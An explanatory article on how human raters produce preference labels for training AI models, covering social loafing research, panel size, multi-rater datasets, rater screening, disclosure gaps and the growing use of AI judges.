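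The experiments by Barefoot and colleagues come closer to preference labelling. They used a panel of 100 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina, who were paid to attend weekly sessions at computer terminals. In one experiment, students rated other students' ideas for using everyday objects, such as a brick or an old telephone directory, from 1 (unimaginative) to 10 (very creative).

The researchers told each student that half the ideas had no other judge. They said that five other judges were scoring the other half and that the final score would be the average of all six. In fact, most ideas had only two judges, one under each instruction. Every judge also scored two standard sets of ideas, one supposedly alone and the other supposedly as one of six.

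| | Average score as sole judge | Average score as one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 39 judges who scored the first standard set alone | 5.87 | 5.57 |
| 46 judges who scored the second standard set alone | 5.80 | 6.07 |
| All 85 judges | 5.83 | 5.84 |

Sharing seems to lower the scores in one group of judges and raise them in the other by almost the same amount. Barefoot and colleagues conclude that loafing occurred only under complicated conditions. A simpler explanation that fits the averages is that the first standard set contained better ideas. That would raise the scores from sole judges in the first row and from shared judges in the second, even if sharing had no effect. Across all the judges, average scores with and without sharing differ by 0.01 points.

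The researchers also measured how widely each judge's scores varied. Judges who stop distinguishing good ideas from dull ones should give scores that are closer together, but sharing the task had no clear effect on the spread.

In another experiment, students chose among five fictitious restaurants. A table gave the price, type of food, service, atmosphere and taste for each one, and students opened its 25 cells one at a time. Each student chose alone in one session, and in the other believed that two other people were also choosing and that the researchers would combine the three choices. This belief made no detectable difference to how many cells students opened, how many they reopened, how long they searched or how they spread their attention across the attributes.

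The table may have been too small to make shortcuts attractive, since about half the students read every cell. A rater comparing two long model responses has much more to skip. The necklace comparison, for example, contains more than 400 words.

The restaurant experiment also varied how many people would eat there. Students choosing for a party of six reopened 2.2 cells on average, compared with 1.0 for those choosing for a party of three. But they spent almost exactly the same time searching, about 300 seconds, and opened slightly fewer different cells. These results give little support to the idea that raters will take more care if the collector tells them how many people their labels will affect.

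### Where sharing did reduce effort

The same students did loaf when they had to produce something. In an anagram task with no time limit, they made as many words as they could from the letters of a longer word. They found 15.6 words when working for an individual score and 14.0 when the researchers said they would average the group's results. They also spent 15% less time on the task when results were to be averaged. Their speed didn't change significantly, so they seem to have given up earlier instead of working more slowly.

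In this version, every group member had the same word, so students might have thought their answers would only duplicate someone else's. The researchers then repeated the task and told group members that each had a different word. Students still spent less time when working for a group score, but the difference was only 6%, and the number of words no longer differed significantly. Barefoot and colleagues conclude in their summary that loafing did not depend on whether effort seemed redundant, but they concede elsewhere that redundancy may have mattered in the first version. The two versions also differed in their words and use of bonuses, so comparing them can't show whether redundancy mattered.

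This matters for labelling because raters on a panel all do the same work. Five raters who judge the same comparison are like the students who all had the same word, while five raters who each judge a different part of a dataset are like the students who had different words.

Brainstorming produced smaller losses. Over four sessions, students listed 7.7 uses for an object when working alone and 7.4 when working for a group score, and they spent 4% less time. In the first two sessions, whether students spent less time depended on who they believed was in their group. Those who believed they were working with anonymous strangers cut their time by 10%, from 330 to 296 seconds. Those who believed they were working with their regular group spent slightly longer than they did alone. In the anagram task, however, students spent less time even when they believed they were working with their regular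 group.

An experiment on counting tones suggests that people may give less attention to shared work when they also have work of their own. Listeners who had only one kind of task, individual or shared, made fewer errors if they shared it with a partner. Listeners who had to count some tones alone and others jointly at the same time made an average error of 0.42 on their own tones and 0.53 on the shared ones. Part of this gap may reflect the sounds themselves, because the shared tones always played in both ears and the individual ones in a single ear. But if the gap does reflect attention, marking some comparisons as shared could make raters less careful on those and more careful on the rest. An experiment that gives each rater only one kind of comparison would not reveal this effect.

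### What keeps people working

Karau and Williams, who combined 78 studies of social loafing in a 1993 meta-analysis, attribute it to what people expect their effort to achieve. In this theory, as Shepperd and Taylor describe it, motivation is the product of three things: the belief that trying harder improves one's performance, the belief that performance affects the outcome, and the value of the outcome minus what one gives up to achieve it. In a group, a person's performance affects their own outcome only if their work affects the group's performance, the group's performance affects what the group gets, and what the group gets affects that person.

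Shepperd and Taylor describe an experiment by Kerr and Bruun (1983) in which the scoring rule changed who made an effort. Participants blew air in pairs, and each believed that they were either more or less able than their partner. Those who believed they were more able tried harder when the better performance determined the pair's result than when the worse one did, and the reverse was true of those who believed they were less able.

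Labelling can work in a similar way. If a collector blocks a response as soon as any rater flags it as unsafe, the most vigilant rater determines the result, and raters who think others are better at spotting problems have a reason to check less carefully.

Shepperd and Taylor tested the link between individual and group performance with 103 undergraduates who listed uses for everyday objects. They offered some groups a prize for finishing in the top 10% and gave them false feedback after four practice rounds. Some participants heard that their group had scored between the 82nd and 92nd percentiles, so a little extra effort might win the prize. Others heard that their group had fallen from the 86th percentile to the 49th. Participants worked hard when they thought their own performance could affect the group's success. In a second experiment, participants also worked hard when the group's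 performance affected what the group received.

The number of people in a session was almost unrelated to how many uses each participant listed. Sessions averaged 4.3 people and varied little in size, so this can't rule out an effect of much larger groups. It does suggest that going from three people to five matters less than whether people think their work counts.

The strongest reason to doubt that loafing affects paid labelling is that the collector can usually tell who gave each answer. Barefoot and colleagues describe loafing as what happens when people think that nobody can measure their own contribution. Shepperd and Taylor expected participants to work hard whenever an experimenter would evaluate their individual output, since a group task then becomes an individual one. In the other condition, they collected everyone's answers in a common box and told participants that they couldn't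 tell who had written what. They could actually tell, because each person's slips of paper were a different size, but such a design depends only on what participants believe about whether their work can be identified.

Group bonuses don't necessarily reduce social loafing. In the second anagram experiment, Barefoot and colleagues promised some students three dollars each if they were among the nine best individuals or, when working for a group score, in one of the three best groups. The bonus had no effect on loafing.

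### Paid raters with individual records

A labelling platform that records every vote under a rater's name differs from the group conditions in most of these experiments. A rater on such a platform who learns that four other people are judging the same comparison may conclude that a careless answer will do little harm, or that the collector can now check their answer against four others. The second conclusion gives raters a reason to take more care, at least if they think that someone does check and that the result affects their work.

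Raters who don't care whether their labels are correct won't lose motivation when they learn that others share the task. The usual form of loafing is therefore more likely among volunteers, or among paid raters who care about accuracy and believe that nobody will check individual answers.

A panel can still be more accurate than one careful rater even if sharing the task causes a fairly large loss of effort. In the earlier effort example, one careful rater is right 80% of the time and a careful panel of five is right 94% of the time. If sharing lowers each person's accuracy to 77%, the panel is still right 92% of the time. Individual accuracy would have to fall to about 67% before the panel did no better than one careful rater, or to about 71% for a panel of three.

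A collector can't use the laboratory results to predict how sharing the task will affect its own raters, because 15% less time on an anagram doesn't correspond to a particular loss of accuracy on a comparison. It could measure the effect by randomly varying the true panel size, telling raters what it is, and including comparisons with known answers. It would need about 2,900 judgments in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, and more if some raters are consistently better than others. It would also need to keep payment and checking the same in both conditions, or it would measure their effects too.

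### Random mistakes and shared shortcuts

Lost effort is easiest to correct when it only makes individual ratings more erratic. Suppose raters score responses out of 10, and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 when they work alone and 2.5 when they share the task. Sharing then raises the standard error of the average of 25 scores from 0.40 to 0.50, and the collector can bring it back to about 0.40 by using 39 raters. If sharing instead makes everyone score 0.3 points too high, the average will also be 0.3 points too high, and adding raters won't change that.

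A uniform shift like this doesn't affect a direct comparison, because it leaves the gap between the two responses the same. It can matter if the collector compares separate scores, when one response was scored by people who thought they were the only rater and the other by people who thought they were on a panel.

A shortcut that favours one kind of response is more dangerous than guessing. Weldon and Gargano found that shared judges used less of the information in front of them. A rater who does the same with model responses might choose the longer one without reading either closely. Suppose the shorter response is better, and careful raters choose it 70% of the time. The table shows how often it wins the majority label if 40% of raters stop taking care and either guess or choose the longer response.

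| Panel size | Everyone careful | 40% guess at random | 40% choose the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 42% |
| 5 | 84% | 72% | 35% |
| 25 | 98% | 89% | 21% |

A larger panel still finds the better response more often when the careless raters guess. But if they all take the shortcut of choosing the longer response, that response gets most of the votes, and adding raters makes the wrong label more certain when the longer response is worse.

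A soft label is less accurate in both cases. With random guessing, the better response gets 62% of the votes on average instead of 70%, which reduces the Bradley-Terry score gap from 0.85 to 0.49. Adding raters only makes the estimate of 62% more precise. The collector can't tell from the vote share alone whether all the raters were careful and split 62/38, or whether some guessed and the careful ones split 70/30.

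The method that Weldon and Gargano applied to job descriptions could help distinguish random guessing from the use of a shortcut. A collector could model raters' choices using features such as length, accuracy and tone, with separate models for people who think they are judging alone and people who know they are on a panel. Random guessing would make all the weights smaller, whereas a shortcut based on length would increase the weight of length relative to accuracy. In the second case, the collector would have reason to correct the instructions before paying for a larger panel.

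## What datasets with several raters per item show

Some datasets keep every rater's vote, so researchers can work out what a different panel would have recorded. Suppose four people judged a comparison and split 3–1. One rater picked at random from the four would have recorded the less popular response 25% of the time. Any three of them would have produced the same majority label as the full panel, but one of the four possible groups of three would have appeared unanimous. To imitate a larger panel, researchers sample these votes with replacement, which assumes that additional raters would have voted like the original ones.

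Re-sampling changes which votes count, but raters cast those votes under the same instructions and with the same belief about who else was judging. Re-sampling therefore can't show how they would have behaved if the collector had told them the panel size. Testing that requires an experiment like those on social loafing.

Most of the datasets also contain something other than choices between two model responses.

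| Dataset | What raters judged | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Two responses side by side | 10,000 pairs, four raters each |
| HelpSteer2 | Each response separately, from 1 to 5 | 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each |
| WMT22 translations | Errors in a translation | 181 source documents, three raters each |
| DICES | Safety of a chatbot conversation | 350 conversations, 123 raters each |
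| Toxicity | Toxicity of a social media comment | 107,620 comments, 17,280 raters in total |
| D3code | Offensiveness of a text | 4,554 texts, 4,309 raters in total |
| PluriHarms | Harmfulness of a prompt, from 0 to 100 | 100 raters in the re-analysis below |

Only MultiPref asked raters for a direct preference. Researchers can turn HelpSteer2 scores into preferences by subtracting one response's score from the other's.

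### Pairs that divide the raters

Zhang and colleagues define preferences on a pair as diverging when raters disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverge on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who clearly preferred it.

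The standard release of HelpSteer2 makes disagreement harder to see because it excludes pairs with high disagreement, leaving about 10,000, and gives only combined scores. Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded pairs and published the individual ratings for both datasets.

The two percentages depend partly on panel size. If 90% of people prefer one response, a random panel of three will disagree 27% of the time, a panel of four 34% and a panel of five 41%. A panel can also agree when the population is divided. If the split is 60/40, a panel of four will be unanimous 16% of the time. Raters also answered different questions in the two datasets, and a HelpSteer2 rater who gives both responses a 4 counts as having no preference. The gap between 39% and 24% therefore doesn't show that people disagree more about the responses in MultiPref.

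To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
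| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The other four categories concern refusals. In MultiPref, 20% of the divided pairs compared two different kinds of refusal, but none in HelpSteer2 did. In one unclear task, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes such a server, and the other shows a command prompt and waits for input.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste causes most disagreement and rater error causes much less. These are the researchers' explanations for other people's votes, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Still, response length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so on many of these pairs a larger panel would measure a difference in taste rather than correct an error.

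### What reward models learn from divided pairs

Keeping all the votes didn't help Bradley-Terry models tell contested pairs from settled ones, and models trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues trained one of these on combined scores. The gap it predicted between the two responses averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.22 when they were divided. For the most sharply divided pairs, where raters had clear preferences on both sides, the average gap was larger, at 1.34.

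The researchers then tested whether a small gap in predicted scores could identify strongly divided pairs. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than one on which raters agreed. Guessing would give 50%. The standard reward models scored between 40% and 49%, whether they were trained on combined labels or on every vote.

An alternative model did better by predicting two numbers for each response, an average score and a variance for how much raters differ. Given one pair of responses that divided raters and one that didn't, it identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It also picked the raters' preferred response about as often as an ordinary model. A collector could use such a model to decide which comparisons to send to more raters, but it can't replace the raters' votes because it would still confuse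 divided and settled pairs about 40% of the time.

Replacing the panel with an AI judge can also hide disagreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%.

Models that predict each rater separately don't necessarily predict dissenters well either. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 such algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings. Predictions were less accurate for raters who often disagreed with others, but not significantly worse for those who had rated fewer items. Some of these dissenters may have been careless, which would make them hard to predict. For those who hold a real minority view, storing their votes doesn't ensure that a model will learn it.

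### More items or more raters

Studies that re-sample votes reach conflicting conclusions about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more raters per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend one rater per item. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Three translators checked every translation, so the researchers could rank the systems using some of the ratings and see whether another selection gave the same ranking.

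The main measure is the chance that a second study ranks the systems in the same order wherever the first study found a significant difference. By this measure, collecting one rating on each of n documents gave consistently more stable results than collecting two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the collector wants the average difference in quality between two systems. This difference varies from one document to the next with variance v, and each rating adds an independent error with variance e. With N documents and K ratings of each, the variance of the average is

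v/N + e/(NK) = (Kv + e)/B

where B = NK is the budget. Increasing K makes the total larger, however noisy the raters are. With v = 1, e = 4 and a budget of 1,000, the standard error is 0.071 with one rating per document, 0.077 with two and 0.118 with ten. A second rating reduces only the rater's error, while a rating of a new document reduces the error from both sources.

Riley and colleagues also tested ways of assigning translations to raters. In the English–German data, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document made rankings about twice as stable as assigning translations without this restriction. A harsh rater then affects every system equally. Likewise, when a rater compares two responses side by side, the rater's harshness affects both equally.

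Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated tests that compare two AI models with human raters. The first model's answers follow the same distribution as the human answers, and the second model's have added noise. The researchers fitted the simulation to existing datasets, varied the number of items and raters, and checked how reliably a statistical test detected the difference between the models.

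The best number of raters depended on how the difference was measured. Accuracy checks whether the most common answer for each item matches the most common human answer, while total variation compares the shares of votes across all answers. For each measure, the table gives the best number of raters per item at the smallest budget that produced a significant result.

| Dataset | Accuracy, lowest p-value | Vote shares, lowest p-value | Vote shares, narrowest confidence interval |
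|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 (budget 2,500) | 120 (budget 1,000) | 5 (budget 1,000) |
| DICES | 1 (budget 1,000) | 80 (budget 500) | 7 (budget 500) |
| D3code | 2 (budget 2,500) | 140 (budget 1,000) | 7 (budget 1,000) |

Suppose humans split 60/40 on an item and a noisier model's answers split 55/45. With enough answers from each, both majorities will favour the same side, so comparing their accuracy won't distinguish the model from the humans. But their vote shares differ by five percentage points, and more answers make this difference easier to detect.

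The large numbers in the middle column need some caution because they are the values with the lowest p-value among those tested, and fewer raters might also have given a significant result. A budget of 1,000 with 120 raters per item covers only about eight comments, and the DICES design covers about six conversations. This can be enough to detect noise that affects every item in a simulation, but eight real comments would be weak evidence of how a model behaves on other subjects. Each simulated model also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so part of the benefit came from sampling the models more often. Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected data, which they say was beyond their budget.

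Korn and Welty (2026), both of Google Research, describe the study in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The study's p-values for vote shares fit this advice, but its confidence intervals favour five to seven raters even for vote shares. For accuracy, Korn and Welty advise adding items instead of raters, so "more than ten" is poor advice for a collector that only wants to know which model usually wins.

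The two studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Riley and colleagues wanted to estimate an average over many documents, and collecting one rating per document does that efficiently. Total variation depends on how raters divide on each item, and a single vote gives almost no information about that. Neither study trained a reward model, which is the case Cheng, Asi and Duchi analysed.

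### When the same raters judge many items

The calculation above also assumes that a rater's error on one item is unrelated to their error on the next, but a strict rater is likely to be strict about everything. Suppose raters' average safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the same five people judge every conversation, differences in strictness give their mean score a standard error of 4.5 points, and adding conversations doesn't reduce it. With 100 people, it falls to 1 point.

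Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much it matters whether the same people rate every conversation. They used the DICES dataset, in which all 123 raters judged every conversation. They re-sampled the ratings either by picking new raters for each conversation or by picking one group and using its ratings throughout, which preserves each person's rating habits.

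With a budget of 1,000 ratings and new raters for each conversation, a measure based on vote shares had its lowest p-value with 40 raters on each of 25 conversations. When the same raters judged every conversation, the lowest p-value came with 100 raters and 10 conversations. Since 100 was the largest number tested, the best number could be higher.

The Toxicity data, where each group of raters had worked through a batch of 20 comments, showed a similar change. Keeping these groups together raised the best number of raters from 9 to 20 and the budget needed for a significant result from 500 to 1,000 ratings. For accuracy, the best number of raters didn't change in either dataset, but the budget needed for Toxicity rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

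Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators seriously consider having more people rate each item. However, when one group judges every conversation in DICES, the number of raters per conversation is also the total number of raters. Going from 40 to 100 increases both, so the result can't show which change helped. A dataset creator who mainly wants to reduce the influence of individual raters' habits could recruit 100 people and have each rate 10 conversations that no one else rates, at the same cost. More raters per conversation would be needed only to measure how opinion divides on a particular conversation.

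Relying on a few raters can also make results look more reliable than they are. Riley and colleagues found that dividing the work equally among raters made the English–German rankings more stable, while concentrating it among fewer raters made the English–Chinese rankings more stable. The English–Chinese raters disagreed more about individual documents but agreed more about the systems overall. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a method can give the same ranking every time and still be further from the true ranking than a less stable method.

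### Removing inconsistent raters

Re-analysis can also show what happens when a collector chooses raters differently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who gave very different scores to similar prompts. In PluriHarms, a rater's harm scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations with AI models, one person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

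In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts. It also raised the average harm score, because more consistent raters tended to see more harm.

That increase is probably smaller than the shift of over 13 points given earlier, which comes from the paper's abstract. In the results section, 13.19 points is the difference between the average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves contributed equally to the overall average, removing the less consistent half would raise it by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

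Some of the 18.6% could come from just having fewer raters. If a panel splits 3–2 and two raters are removed at random, the majority changes 30% of the time. Comparing the filtered panels with panels that lost the same number of raters at random would separate this effect from the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

The measure of inconsistency may also favour raters with extreme views. If someone gives every prompt a harm score above 90, their scores can never differ by 15 points, so they look consistent even if they don't distinguish between prompts. In four of the seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. A rater who noticed the difference and scored the two prompts 20 points apart would count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule.

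On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of raters' paired scores still differed by more than 30 points. This is better evidence that many raters lack a settled view or respond to the wording. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a collector would have to identify these raters by giving people similar or repeated items rather than a background questionnaire.

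These are harm scores for single prompts. The effect on preference labels could be smaller, because a consistently lenient rater still puts two responses in the same order as a stricter rater would. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. But removing unreliable raters, like the screening test described earlier, can change the substance of the labels, in this case towards stricter judgments of harm.

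### Conditions that affect all the raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing work could also change which responses raters prefer. For example, someone who has spent hours reviewing disturbing material might start to favour responses that offer immediate emotional comfort.

The argument starts from a Bradley-Terry model in which the score gap between two responses depends on the rater's state. Suppose rested raters prefer the more comforting response 50% of the time and strained raters 70% of the time, and raters are strained during 30% of their judgments. The comforting response then gets 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56% of the votes. As with a shared shortcut, adding raters who work under the same conditions doesn't correct the shift from 50% to 56%.

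If raters on a panel work under the same conditions, their votes may be correlated, and the panel would then provide less information than the same number of independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two raters, the average of 25 votes is only as precise as the average of about seven independent ones. High agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shared conditions could cause the agreement.

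Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with predictions and a test plan. Nobody has tested it directly on preference labels. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. The strain might carry over if the same people also compare model responses, but there is much less evidence about that work. Public preference datasets usually don't record what raters saw beforehand, how long they had worked or when they took breaks, so re-sampling the votes can't separate strained raters from rested ones.

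One proposed test is to look for signs of the effect in the responses of publicly available models. This could show that a model offers comfort unusually early or strongly, but the developer might have wanted that style, or the model might have learned it from other training data. A more convincing test would be to randomly assign raters to review either distressing or neutral material, then ask both groups to judge the same comparisons.

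## How developers and platforms recruit, assign and report raters

How much these effects matter for a particular model depends on details that usually only its developer knows, such as how many raters judged the responses and which comparisons each rater judged. Three papers from OpenAI and Anthropic, published between 2020 and 2022, describe their raters in unusual detail, but developers disclose much less about the raters for their latest models.

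### Three early projects

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Their raters came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and OpenAI paid them by the hour. New raters received paid training, in which they sometimes learned which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The team kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers.

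Most comparisons then went to a single rater. But 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement and show raters where they had disagreed. Raters could also discuss hard comparisons in a chat room. They therefore probably knew that others judged some of the same comparisons and that researchers checked the answers. The experiments on social loafing give little reason to expect that raters would try much less hard when their work was checked this way.

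The InstructGPT team (Ouyang and colleagues) used a similar procedure. It tested whether applicants flagged the same sensitive text as the researchers, ranked responses as the researchers did, and wrote good answers to sensitive prompts. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two tests and 6 out of 7 on the third. The team also asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and made the final selection subjectively. It kept the group of raters small to make close communication easier.

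Anthropic put less weight on agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) reviewed roughly 20 crowdworkers who accounted for about 80% of the data. They looked mainly at how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations with the model were, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. Raters largely used their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", though Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful. Coyne points out that Anthropic also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed some of the designers' judgment with the raters' own.

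| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Contractors from three suppliers | About 40 contractors | About 20 people gave 80% of the data |
| Raters per comparison | Usually one | Usually one | Apparently one |
| Main basis for selection | Speed, agreement with researchers | Agreement with researchers, writing | Quality of conversations |
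| Form of judgment | Nine-point scale | Ranking of four to nine responses | Eight-point scale |
| Average agreement | 72% between raters | 73% between raters | About 63% |
| Shared channel | Chat room | Chat room | Slack |

The "apparently one" for Anthropic is inferred from its interface. As Lambert describes it, the person talking to the model also chose between its two responses. The conversation normally continues from the chosen response, so adding a second rater would be awkward. This setup also determines assignment, since people judge the responses to their own prompts. Lambert asks whether someone else should do the judging, since a prompt's author may favour a response that flatters or agrees with them.

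All three projects reduced the judgments to winners and losers for training. Neither OpenAI paper describes telling raters how many other people were judging the same comparison.

### What the agreement rates mean

The summarisation project's figures allow a rough test of what a larger panel would have added. Suppose raters split 83/17 on every comparison. Two random raters then agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured. A majority of three picks the more popular summary 92% of the time. If the researchers also split 83/17, that majority agrees with a researcher 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. In the project's data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

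Raters would also agree with each other 72% of the time if they were unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. In that case, a majority of three would agree with the researchers no more often than one rater would. The observed gain therefore suggests that many of the disputed comparisons had a more popular answer, which panels of three found more reliably. The gain doesn't show whether the dissenters were wrong or had different tastes. The team still usually bought only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

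High agreement can also come from people talking to one another. The researchers on the project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed them. Chat rooms could have had a similar effect on raters. Raters who have settled hard cases together do not vote independently, so a larger panel would improve the label less.

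The question raters are asked also affects how often they agree. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared a single overall judgment with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Raters agreed 61.7% of the time on the overall judgment, 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When one response is more helpful and the other is safer, two people can agree on both points and still disagree about which response is better overall.

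OpenAI told raters labelling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. This change in instructions could reverse a label even if the same rater judged the same responses.

### How much the choice of raters mattered

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's results depended on which raters they had hired. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6%. This small difference suggests replacing some raters with others from the same pool would have changed little. The test doesn't show what a different pool would have preferred,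 because all five groups had passed the same screening.

The team also hired another group from the same suppliers, without a screening test, to judge the finished models. This group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 models. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters, so screening for agreement with the researchers didn't produce unusually high agreement among the raters it selected. But both groups came from the same labour market and may have judged different comparisons.

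Stiennon and colleagues found that removing raters who agreed less often with others did not improve the reward model. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but still worth including.

Individual tastes carry more weight in Anthropic's data because a small group of raters did most of the work. If 20 people supply 80% of the labels in equal shares, each supplies 4%, twice the share of a rater in the earlier example of 50 people splitting the work equally. Five of those 20 who shared an unusual taste would supply a fifth of the dataset, even if hundreds of other people contributed the remaining 20%. Readers can therefore learn little about whose preferences a dataset contains from the total number of raters unless the developer also reports how the work was divided.

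### Whether one rater per comparison is normal

Xiao and colleagues say that each comparison usually has at most one rater. They base this on the cost of a second vote rather than a survey of developers. They also acknowledge that some studies assume majority labels instead. The two OpenAI papers support the claim for their own projects. Some public research datasets, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, collect several votes per pair.

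"One rater per comparison" can also understate how much one person decides. A single ranking by an InstructGPT rater produced up to 36 comparisons, and on most prompts the reward model learned from only one person's ranking. Its training set covered about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 830 per person if 40 people shared them equally.

Chat products collect comparisons from their users, a much larger pool of raters. Lambert describes how ChatGPT showed him two responses with a prompt to pick the one he preferred. A company can collect votes this way from a vast number of users but still have only one vote per pair. Some companies train models on these votes, while others use them only for evaluation.

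The use of one rater per comparison is well documented for two influential projects and plausible wherever human labels are expensive. There is no public information on whether it is still the norm for the leading commercial models.

### How often papers leave these facts out

In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) checked 200 randomly chosen papers from 2013 to 2018 that mentioned machine learning, in fields ranging from medicine to linguistics. They judged that 45 involved creating new human labels. Many of these included little information about the people who did the labelling.

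| Missing information | Papers, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| How the raters were trained | 38 |
| Number of raters per item | 31 |
| How the raters were paid | 31 |
| Total number of raters | 29 |
| What instructions they had | 22 |
| Who the raters were | 19 |

Of the 14 papers that gave the number of raters per item, eight used one, five used two and one used three. Six papers said that more than one person labelled every item, and only three of those reported a measure of agreement.

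Even when a paper contains this information, it can be hard to find. At least four members of Geiger's team read each paper, and they initially disagreed about how many people had labelled each item for about half the papers. Most disagreements in the study arose because some readers missed a passage that others found.

The survey covers older papers about classification, and none of the 45 reported using paid crowdwork platforms, so its percentages don't carry over to preference data. But more recent accounts describe similar gaps. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, including HelpSteer3-Preference. Coyne finds that developers often explain their choices about raters only partly, or not at all.

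Developers often buy labels from outside companies, and Lambert says that the default contract terms often forbid publishing them. In his example, a supplier delivers weekly batches over six weeks for about $500,000. The developer and the supplier agree on detailed instructions beforehand and adjust the work as batches arrive. Meta, for instance, reported collecting data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A single agreement rate for data collected in batches could hide changes in the instructions, the raters and the models they were judging.

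### How much of the judging AI now does

The leading companies don't publish what share of their preference labels comes from AI, but Lambert's price estimates suggest that AI could easily produce most of them. In 2026, one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. A developer that spent 10% of a $10,000 budget on AI labels at a cent each and the rest on human labels at a dollar each would get 100,000 AI labels and 9,000 human labels, so AI would supply about 92% of the total.

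Developers still use human labels. Academic studies find that AI preference labels perform about as well, but according to Lambert, the leading companies regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some researchers send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to AI. NVIDIA uses both AI feedback and human labels from Scale AI for its recent models.

If one AI model judges every comparison, the dataset in effect has only one rater. Asking the model the same question five times measures its preference more precisely, but all five answers share its biases, such as the tendency of language models to prefer their own responses. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have more random noise and AI labels have more systematic bias, though human raters can also introduce systematic bias by taking the same shortcuts.

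The developer also has more direct control over an AI rater than over a human one. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares two responses using a principle drawn at random from a written list. The random draw works like the random assignment of human raters. If the developer chose the principle for each comparison, it could influence the result, much as someone collecting human labels could by choosing the rater.

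### A dispute about a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks models using votes from visitors, who compare responses from two models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticised the site over private testing and unequal sampling, and the platform published a reply. The dispute concerns a public ranking, but developers face similar choices when they collect labels for training.

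Private testing lets a company try several versions of a model and publish the score of only one. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove this exaggeration. If the versions do differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development.

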